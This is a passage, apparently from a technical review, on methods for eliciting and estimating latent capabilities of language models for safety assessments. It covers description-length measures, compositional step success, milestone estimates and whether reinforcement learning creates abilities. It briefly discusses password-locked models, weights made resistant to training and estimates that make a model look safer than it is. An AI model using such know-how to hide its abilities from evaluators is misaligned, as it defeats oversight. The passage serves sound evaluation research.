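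To see what happens when an ability really is missing, they also ran their method on versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during pretraining, trying to make the model write in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could produce 40 to 42 of the scripts, but the shift adapter managed only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter produced 38 to 41. LoRA had enough capacity to teach the early model scripts that the shift adapter could not bring out. An assessor who tried only LoRA would have missed this difference between the two stages, because LoRA succeeded easily at both.

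### What the number of bits depends on

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model and data. If an assessor cuts the learning rate to a tenth, the loss may fall more slowly and EDL may rise, even though the model's initial abilities are the same. The slow model in the 1,000-label example might lack any knowledge of the task, or it might only have been trained badly. Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the algorithm fixed in comparisons. For a safety assessment, it would also be worth trying several algorithms and reporting the lowest EDL that reaches a given test performance, since an attacker can search for an efficient algorithm.

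Bad training data can also hide an ability. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems paired with explanations that belonged to other problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. They then heavily compressed the fine-tuning update, which weakened its most damaging parts. Accuracy rose to 82.9%, higher than before training. The update had therefore contained something useful, but the drop in accuracy alone would have suggested that the training had elicited nothing.

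Instead of using EDL, David and colleagues measure information by the size of the smallest compressed update that keeps 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. With the same mathematics data, this was 0.41 bits per number in the update for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is perhaps surprising because the second model is specialised in mathematics. The compression method also mattered. At about the same file size, one method kept 86% of the improvement and another kept 3%.

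EDL also depends on the code. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) finds that the label-by-label method typically gives an estimate several times larger than a method built around a teacher model. A ratio between two models measured the same way is therefore more informative than either total.

Small totals are also hard to measure precisely. Donoway and colleagues show that the random error in EDL grows with the square root of the number of examples. If the loss on a typical label varies by about 1 bit, a run with 1,000 training labels and 1,000 test labels has a standard error of about 45 bits. An error that size is small enough to distinguish 750 bits from 8, but far too large to distinguish 8 from zero. Using 20 training labels and a very large test set would reduce the error to between 4 and 5 bits, and averaging several runs would reduce it further.

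Even a perfect measurement would not identify a number of bits at which eliciting ends and teaching begins, because models can lack different amounts of what a task requires. A model that lacks one of ten necessary facts needs less information than a model that lacks nine. An assessor can make the result easier to interpret by running the same procedure on reference models, such as a password-locked model that has the ability and a model whose training data excluded it. A high number of bits can still mislead if a developer has made the weights resistant to training, as with the models whose medical knowledge was suppressed during pretraining.

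### When nobody has the correct answers

Measuring EDL requires labelled answers to train the model and to test it. For some tasks, such as finding a new mathematical proof or writing working software, nobody can write the answers but a program can check them. Reinforcement learning can then replace the labelled training data, and an assessor can count how many parameters the model needs in order to improve. Donoway and colleagues' theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment gives a parameter count but no EDL. The experiment also works only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

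When no checker exists, the model's own judgments may supply the training labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for a set of labels that fit together, then fine-tunes the model on them. The experiments used Llama 3 models on three kinds of judgment: whether a mathematical solution is correct, whether an answer repeats a common misconception, and how helpful and harmless a reply is. The method matched training on correct labels in all three and did better than training on labels from crowdworkers.

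The researchers could confirm this only because they had correct labels for the test. Without them, an assessor could not easily tell accurate labels from coherent mistakes. Computing EDL on the model's own labels would not solve the problem, because a low EDL could mean only that the model's labels were easy for it to predict.

Open-ended tasks, such as planning an attack, are harder still to measure. A good plan can take many forms, so if an assessor measured how many bits a model needs to learn to predict an expert's plans, much of the loss would reflect the expert's wording and choice among equally good options. The assessor could instead measure parts of the task that have known answers, such as identifying a piece of equipment or finding an error in a procedure. Low totals on all of these would show that the parts are easy to elicit, but the model might still be unable to combine them.

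## Success that comes from combining existing skills

A model may be able to do every part of a task and still fail at the whole. If it later manages to combine them, its success will seem sudden to an assessor who tested only the whole task. Testing the parts might have allowed the assessor to expect it, but only with a sound way to estimate the task's success rate from the success rates of its parts.

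### How small gains on steps multiply

The arithmetic of long sums, where every digit has to be right, applies to any chain of steps. If a single mistake ruins the run, and mistakes are independent, a model that gets step j right with probability p_j completes all M steps with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* gives the example of a five-step problem. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.3 solves the problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.0024. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the model solves the problem with probability 0.168. The success rate on each step has a little more than doubled, but the success rate on the full problem has risen about seventyfold.

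The paper treats a problem as out of reach if 128 attempts all fail. With a success rate of 0.0024, that would happen about 73% of the time, so the zero says little. Roughly 1,200 attempts would usually catch a success. With more steps, however, sampling soon becomes hopeless:

| Chance of getting each step right | Success on five steps | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success | Success on twenty steps | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success |
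|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | about 1,200 | one in 29 billion | about 86 billion |
| 50% | 3% | 95 | one in a million | about 3 million |
| 70% | 17% | 17 | 0.08% | about 3,800 |
| 90% | 59% | 4 | 12% | 24 |

Testing the steps separately takes far fewer attempts. If the model succeeds at each step 30% of the time, 50 tries at each of the twenty steps would be 1,000 short tests, and the product of the measured rates would have a standard error of about a factor of 2.6. That is easily precise enough to distinguish a success rate of one in 29 billion from one in a thousand, provided that the steps are independent.

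### Training on single operations only

The researchers used a framework called Algebrarium to invent four algebraic systems for testing whether real models follow the product rule. One is loosely based on the Enigma cipher machine. In it, the model combines two three-letter settings by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. For example, ACZ and BBC make BDB. The other systems use coded movements along a line, knitting instructions that can cancel each other out, and turns of a Rubik's cube.

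The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by reinforcement learning on 3,200 single operations from each system, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. They also tested each step of a chain on its own, supplying the correct result of the steps before it. The product of the success rates on the individual steps predicted success on the whole chain, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Of the problems that a model had failed 128 times in a row before training, 22.6% became reliably solvable, which the researchers defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The models solved these newly solvable problems about 60% of the time on average, although their training had included no chains.

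A high correlation shows that the product ranks problems correctly, but not that it gives the right probability. The correlation would be just as high if models always succeeded half as often as the product predicts. Before training, some of the Llama and Gemma models did so badly on both steps and chains that there was little variation in their scores to correlate.

Training greatly improved Llama and Gemma models on operations they had been bad at, but made them worse at some they had mastered. When overall success is the product of the steps' success rates, halving one rate cancels the benefit of doubling another, so an assessor who tracks only the average step score could predict a jump that doesn't happen.

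### When chaining is itself the missing skill

The product rule assumes that a model that can do each step can also combine them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) found a case where this was false. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels, and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct worked answers with the function definitions removed, so the model had to remember what each function did.

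Next came reinforcement learning. One copy of the model practised single functions, and another practised pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), in which one function acts on the output of the other. Yuan and colleagues tested both copies on functions they had left out of this practice. The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of single functions right, but it could hardly chain them:

| Functions in the chain | Product rule, at 90% per function | After practice on single functions | After practice on pairs |
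|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | below 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 73% | near zero | 27% |
| 4 | 66% | near zero | about 15% |

Multiplying the model's success rates on single functions would have predicted 73% success on chains of three, but the model almost never solved them. Those rates also would not have predicted that training on pairs would raise success on chains of three to 27%.

Most of the shortfall seems to come from the chaining, though part may come from harder inputs, since a function inside a chain can receive a longer string than it would on its own. Yuan and colleagues used another language model to classify the answers to chains of three functions. Before any practice on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the chain, and over 35% misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answers ignored the chain, and the most common failure was a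 mistake on a single function.

Extra samples did not make up for the missing skill. On chains of five, a model trained with reinforcement learning on both single functions and pairs beat the model from before that training, and its lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt each to about 25 with 1,024. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found something similar in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, using a model they had pretrained on simple symbol-rewriting steps. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Fine-tuning can also fail to teach the skill. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their model on its own correct answers to pairs, it reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three.

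The same gap appears in mathematics problems, which are closer to real work than string functions are. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed when a problem needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems where solving one requires the answer to the other. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 74% on chains of three problems, compared with 46% after training on ordinary problems.

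*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. It gives the example of an assistant that can look up the weather, search a database and change a calendar entry, but has to learn to use the result of one action to choose the next.

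A model that can chain steps may still struggle with particular arrangements of them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones. They continued to struggle with expressions nested on the right, such as a + (b × (c + d)), which uses the same three operations as the balanced example.

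A model may also have two good methods but fail to use each where it works best. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suits one type of puzzle. The model picked between them at random and scored about 80% on short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, it matched the method to the puzzle and scored at least 95% on both types. Models that had learned only one method stayed at 50% to 60%. Testing each method separately before reinforcement learning would have shown that the model had both, but not that it was choosing badly between them.

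### How to test the parts

An assessor can test a step fairly by giving the model the correct results of all the earlier steps and asking it to do the next one. If the model now succeeds, its failure on the whole task probably came from an earlier mistake. If it still fails, it has trouble with the step itself.

In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 leading models that accept images as well as text. They divided 10 tasks about pictures and videos into 46 smaller questions, some of which depended on the answers to others. They asked each dependent question in three ways: with no help, with correct answers to the earlier questions, and with wrong answers to them. Correct earlier answers raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 41% to 72%, removing 54% of the errors, but left about three-quarters of the errors on questions about space and time. The low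 reasoning scores were therefore largely due to earlier mistakes, while the errors about space and time came more from difficulty with those questions themselves.

The step that most limits a model's success is not always its weakest. In one task, supplying the answer to a single question raised accuracy on the final question from 27% to 65%, even though the model was less accurate on another question. Across the tasks, supplying the most helpful single answer gave 84% of the improvement from supplying all of them. The product rule cannot show this because it treats every step as equally necessary.

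Giving a model the results of earlier steps also shows it how to divide up the task. On reasoning questions, 10 of the 12 models did better when given wrong earlier answers than when given none, presumably because the list of smaller questions outlined a method. A model can therefore pass a test of each step and still be unable to plan the steps itself.

An assessor needs to test separately whether a model can chain steps together, preferably using steps that it almost never gets wrong. If a model does each of five steps correctly 99% of the time, it should complete about 95% of the chains (0.99^5). A model that completes only 20% has a problem with planning or combining the steps, and more practice on the individual steps would hardly help.

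### Estimates from milestones and expert help

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for estimating success rates on long tasks that models almost never complete. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared the estimates from both methods with the success rates they observed.

The milestone method divides a task into stages that the model must pass in order. At each milestone, the tester starts the model as if it had already passed the ones before, then multiplies the results:

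P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given milestone 1) × …

Splitting the task into milestones makes a rare success measurable, as with the staged estimates for very long answers. If a model passes each of three milestones 10% of the time, a hundred complete runs would probably all fail, but a hundred attempts at each milestone would produce about ten successes.

Expert best-of-N estimates the success rate on tasks where the model gets stuck at a milestone. At each step, the tester samples several actions and ranks them by the probability the model assigns them. An expert then chooses the highest-ranked action that would make progress. If that action is number i in the ranking, the tester multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the top action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

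Højmark and colleagues tried the methods on ten tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish, and 100 times per milestone. These are five of the results:

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate | Runs with the right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a program twice | 2 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Debugging a program and using its output | 2 | 36% | 5% | 40% |
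| Calculating quantities of freon | 2 | 56% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Following puzzles through a series of folders | 5 | 39% | 0.4% | 79% |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 8 | 95% | 0.4% | 96% |

Both methods underestimated the true rate on all ten tasks. The milestone method erred because of solutions its designers had not foreseen. When Højmark and colleagues counted only runs that submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the true rate was within the method's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted every run with the right final answer, it was outside the interval for seven. They had chosen the tasks for their natural order, so the method would probably do worse on tasks like a large debugging job, where a programmer can fix the faults in many orders.

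Expert best-of-N goes wrong for another reason, which is that it at least halves the estimate at every action, even when any sensible action would work. The doubling task has eight easy steps, and eight halvings give 1/256, or 0.4%, which is the estimate in the table. Adding trivial steps to an easy task could therefore give it the same estimate as a very hard one. The method is still useful because an expert's choices can lead a model into rare behaviour that unaided runs would not reach. But for a dangerous task, the errors in both methods make a model look safer than it is.

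### Correlated mistakes and saved progress

Multiplying milestone rates gives the overall success rate, even when the milestones are not independent, as long as each rate is the chance of passing a milestone given that the model reached it by itself. Testers who start the model from a prepared position measure a different rate, and the two can differ greatly when hidden causes affect a whole run.

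If a model misreads a task's notation in 70% of runs and otherwise makes no mistakes, it will pass each of the task's five steps 30% of the time when a tester starts each step fresh. Multiplying those rates gives an estimated success rate of 0.24% for the whole task. The true rate is 30%, because a run that begins with the right reading keeps it to the end. Højmark and colleagues reduced the risk of such an underestimate by starting each milestone from one of the model's own successful runs, which would carry the right reading forward.

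If one mistake ruins a run and the tester doesn't know how mistakes at different steps are related, the steps' success rates only set limits on the success rate of the whole task. The task can succeed at most as often as its weakest step, and its failure rate can be at most the sum of the steps' failure rates. If each of five steps succeeds 30% of the time, the whole task could succeed anywhere from 0% to 30% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the range is 95% to 99%. Correlations between mistakes therefore matter less when the steps are nearly perfect than when the model is still bad at them.

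The product rule also assumes that the model cannot recover from a mistake. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines how the chance of success depends on how much progress a failure erases. Let p be the chance of passing each of k milestones and B the total number of attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. When success is rare, the chance of finishing is about B × p^k if each failure sends the model back to the beginning, and about (Bp)^k / k! if the model keeps its progress.

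If a task has four milestones and a model has a 10% chance of passing a milestone on each attempt, its chance of finishing within 40 attempts depends on whether it keeps its progress. A model that has to start again after every failure needs four successes in a row, and finishes about 0.3% of the time. A model that keeps its progress needs four successes in total, and finishes about 58% of the time. A tester who changed the scaffold to save the model's work would therefore see a sudden rise in the success rate, even though the model had not improved at any step.

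Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their analysis to a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. If failure erases all progress, those forty failures show with 97.5% confidence that a model would have at most a 1% chance of finishing in 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, they show this for only 10 attempts. Both figures depend on three assumptions that the forty failures do not test: there is no other route to the goal, no hidden cause links the attempts, and the prepared starting positions are no harder than those a model would reach by itself.

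### When an assessor can see it coming

Success that comes from combining skills is easiest to predict when people already know the steps a task requires. An assessor can then calculate how reliably a model must perform each step. To complete a task one time in ten, a model needs a success rate of about 63% on each of five steps, or 89% on each of twenty. At 70% on each of twenty steps, it would succeed less than once in a thousand runs and appear unable to do the task, but a moderate improvement on each step would make success a serious possibility.

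This forecast holds only if the model can chain steps together. Assessors could test that with harmless material, because the skill seems to carry over between subjects. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basics of Countdown and then trained it to chain string functions. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles was 35%, compared with 17% for a model with the same basics but no training in chaining. A model that could chain string functions but had never learned the Countdown basics failed completely. So if a model can do every step of a dangerous task but chains them badly, training on unrelated puzzles might be enough to make it capable of the whole task.

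Lacking the ability to do one step can prevent a model from completing a task, however good it is at the other steps. If a model gets each of nineteen steps right 95% of the time but never gets the twentieth right, its average step score is 90% and its chance of finishing is zero. However, showing that a model cannot do a step requires as much care as showing that it cannot do any other task. Even if the model fails the step 100 times in a row, its true success rate on that step could still be 3%, which would give it about a 1% chance of finishing. The model might also find a way to complete the task without that step.

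If nobody has yet done a task, such as finding a new kind of proof, the assessor may not know which steps it requires. Testing the skills it is likely to need can still show that a model is well prepared. But without a complete list of steps, the assessor can't multiply the model's success rates on each one to estimate its chance of completing the task, and the model may lack a skill that nobody thought to test.

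## Whether further training adds capabilities or brings them out

When a model starts to succeed at a task after reinforcement learning, the training may have taught it something new, or it may only have made a rare success common. Sampling the base model many times could reveal a rare success beforehand, but not an ability it had yet to learn. Researchers have found evidence for both explanations, and they disagree partly because they have tested different kinds of problems.

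### Why training needs an occasional success

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model trains on attempts that it has just made itself. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model makes several attempts at each problem. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

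Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in a group of eight passes, its advantage is about +2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rewards for that problem then have no effect on the model. This happens often with hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a success.

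*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train models to produce a particular quotation. The training failed completely on some models, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, because they gave the quotation too little probability at the start. It also failed on the locked models that output random tokens, even though those models had the ability in their weights, so a failure of reinforcement learning does not show that a model lacks an ability.

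### What the support theorem rules out

Wu and colleagues turn this dependence on earlier successes into a theorem. Let q be the base model's probability distribution over answers to a question, and π the distribution after reinforcement learning. If supp means the set of correct answers with a probability above zero, then

supp(π) ⊆ supp(q).

A correct answer that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards. In the proof, the trained model begins as a copy of the base model, and each update uses only answers sampled from the current model. An answer with zero probability is never sampled, so it contributes nothing to the update and stays at zero.

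The theorem rules out almost nothing for real language models, because softmax gives every answer some probability, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They also derive a corollary that the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's as k grows without limit. But any model with a nonzero success rate eventually solves the problem given unlimited attempts, so both models' pass@k approaches 100% and the corollary holds trivially.

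Another weakness of the proof is its assumption that an update cannot affect an answer that contributed nothing to it. A language model's answers all depend on the same weights, so training on one problem can change its answers to another, as it did for the models that solved chains of operations after being trained on single ones. The assumption would hold for a lookup table with a separate entry for every answer.

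Wu and colleagues also give a version with a probability threshold ε, in which a correct answer too rare to appear in the training samples remains too rare after training. They argue that because such an answer never earns a reward, its probability can rise only when training lowers the probability of wrong answers and spreads the difference among the other answers. For an answer of T tokens, K updates with step size η can multiply its probability by at most e^(2ηTK). With 1,000 tokens and 1,000 updates, that factor is about 7 for a step size of 10^-6, but about 10^87 for a step size of 10^-4. The proof lets ε shrink towards zero, where any finite factor is negligible, so it gives no guarantee for a fixed threshold such as one in 8,192.

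The threshold makes the claim testable, because researchers can sample a model many times before and after training and count the problems that cross the threshold in each direction.

### Base models that catch up with their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained all of the trained models' reasoning paths.

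Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, while the average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

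Wu and colleagues counted such gains and losses on 3,404 problems, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. They used ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had received unusually long reinforcement learning. Both the original and the trained model solved 2,388 of the problems, and neither solved 793. Only the trained model solved 48, and only the original solved 175. The same pattern of more losses than gains appeared in the totals for all the other models they tested. (The original model here was not a base model in the strict sense, because its developer had already trained it on the written reasoning of a larger model.)

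Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always took the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the original model 64 times on each problem. It solved 23.5% of them with one sample on average, 60% with four, and all 29 with 64. Training therefore added no new abilities on these problems, but they were fairly easy for the original model. Even with 29 successes out of 29, the original model could still be unable to solve up to about 10% of similar problems, at 95% confidence.

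Much of the early improvement in Du and colleagues' other experiments came from how the model presented its answers. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, they found that reinforcement learning had mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as step breaks and the markers around the final answer. When marking required the right format, adding those features to the original model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Scores changed much less when the marking ignored format.

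### Getting the gain by sampling alone

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model's existing preferences, a sampler should do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw each answer with a probability proportional to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the whole answer and α is usually 4. When α is 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

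Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model opens with A 40% of the time and then always gives the same answer. The other 60% of the time, it opens with B and then splits evenly between two answers. The answer that starts with A is the most likely, at 40% against 30% for each of the others. Power sampling with α = 4 would pick it 61% of the time, but sampling at a temperature of 1/4 would pick it only 16% of the time, because A is the less likely first token.

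No one can calculate p^α for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The sampler picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. The sampler keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable each version is under the base model.
4. It repeats the rewriting several times, then moves on to the next block.

This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but needs no checker or training data. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems first used to test Codex:

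| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| GRPO on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% |

On MATH-500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from training. Lowering the temperature alone achieved 67%, so an assessor could have found most of the gain by changing one setting.

Power sampling favours answers to which the model already gives a high probability, whether or not they are right. If a wrong answer starts out twice as likely as the right one, the method makes it 16 times as likely as the right one. Reinforcement learning with a checker can instead make the right answer the more likely of the two. Power sampling should therefore do best where the model's most likely answer is usually correct, and worse on harder problems.

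### Borrowing one token in 25

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which of a trained model's choices produce its gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, a competition for American school students. Training raised pass@1, measured over 16 attempts per problem, from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then ran both models side by side. At each step, if the two models' most probable next tokens were the same, the base model sampled a token as usual. If they differed, the procedure used the trained model's top choice. This happened at about 4% of positions, and it recovered 90.5% of the gain (with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%). Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared this with smaller changes:

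| How the answers were produced | pass@1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's top choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The side-by-side procedure usually opened with "Alright" because the trained model did. The tokens borrowed later added another 5.2 percentage points, more than the opening had. Using the base model's own top choice in the same places gave less than a third of that increase, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's choices.

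Power sampling recovered none of the gain on AIME. On the 2024 problems it scored 9.6%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always taking the most probable token scored 13.3%. A version that rewrote text only from selected positions scored 9.8% on all 120 problems. On the easier MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain for three models.

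These shares are much lower than Karan and Du's, partly because Zhang, Lu and colleagues started from a stronger baseline, ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature of 0.6. The sampler also worked poorly on long answers. The proportion of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, so some of the failure may be due to the method rather than the base model's abilities.

The borrowed choices were hard to imitate with simple rules. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, often before checking its work, while the base model wrote it 0.3 times. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at positions chosen by fixed rules cut its score to 4.5%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also examined successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three-quarters of the changes in those responses were ordinary differences in wording, so it is hard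 to tell which changes mattered.

They also repeated the comparison with up to 256 attempts per problem:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 29.7% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 27.3% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
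| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 42.6% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, borrowed tokens | 27.2% | 40.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

The base models caught up at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues' results would suggest. Luck may explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A model that gives more varied answers is more likely to include the right one by chance, and the smaller base model averaged 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, against 8.0 for its trained version.

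### Whether the borrowed decisions were latent

An ability can depend on a few decisions that the base model would not usually make. To judge whether such an ability is latent, it is better to measure how often the base model reaches the right answer by any path than how often it would make those exact decisions. The decisions are few only relative to the length of a response. The combined responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 borrowed tokens in each. If the base model had a one-in-three chance of making each of these choices, it would make all 250 about once in 10^119 attempts. But many different texts lead to the right answer, and within 256 attempts the base model reached it on about as many problems as the trained model.

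The gain from the opening word was latent even if only a little prompting is allowed, because anyone could have started the base model's answer with "Alright". The size of the gain is uncertain, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. An assessor would also have had to think of the word, which Zhang, Lu and colleagues got from the trained model.

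The remaining borrowed tokens are different because they came from a model with different weights. If a grandmaster advises a club player on one move in 25, the player will win more games, but the advice is not part of the player's own ability. The experiment shows where the trained model's advantage lies, but not whether the base model could have found those tokens unaided. Zhang, Lu and colleagues add that it also doesn't show that training created lines of reasoning the base model could never have produced.

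Whether further training adds a capability or brings it out is easier to answer once the assessor specifies what the model is allowed. If the assessor allows 256 attempts and has a checker, the ability to solve most of the problems that the trained model solves was probably latent before the training. If the assessor allows one attempt and a good prompt, most of the trained model's extra reliability was absent before the training.

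### When training extends what a model can do

Mathematics benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting new abilities because pretraining has already covered so much mathematics. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training models from scratch on invented word problems, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models had 100 million parameters and were pretrained on problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which excluded lucky guesses.

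On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, the result depended on the training material. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are at the edge of the model's competence, where it usually fails on the first attempt but succeeds within many. They argue that this reconciles the earlier results, because the studies that found no gain when models were allowed many attempts at each problem mostly used familiar kinds of mathematics and programming.

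They also varied how much of the pretraining data put the word problems in a second setting, with different surface details but the same underlying arithmetic. When simple problems in that setting made up 0.1% or less of the data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems of 20 operations. Whether later training worked therefore depended on a small amount of pretraining data that might hardly affect a benchmark score.

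A rise in pass@128 can still come from a model doing familiar steps more reliably. If a task takes twenty steps, raising the success rate on each step from 70% to 90% raises pass@128 from about 10% to nearly 100%. Testing the steps separately could have given some warning of this rise.

Longer training sometimes produces further gains. When Du and colleagues continued a run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off, accuracy with lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. ProRL had reported larger gains from prolonged training, particularly on puzzles that the original model seemed unable to solve. Because the original model often lost marks for format, Wu and colleagues retested ProRL with clearer prompts and more forgiving answer extraction. Some real gains remained, for example on colouring larger graphs, but there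 were still more losses than gains.

More training can also narrow what a model can do. In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 training steps. By the end, the model solved 5 problems it hadn't solved before training, but no longer solved 61 that it had. The starting point may matter as much as the length of the run. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes work by Bansal and colleagues in which reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models improved pass@k at both small and large k. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples first, reinforcement learning mostly made them more consistent.

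### Solutions supplied by a stronger model

In distillation, a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, so it can learn from problems on which its own attempts always fail. The solutions add information from outside the model, so sampling the model before training cannot reveal what they will contain.

Wu and colleagues compared fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning from the same starting point. On the olympiad problems, fine-tuning raised pass@256 from 78.2% to 81.8%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 72.9%. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, fine-tuning raised it from 63.2% to 66.9% and reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.2%.

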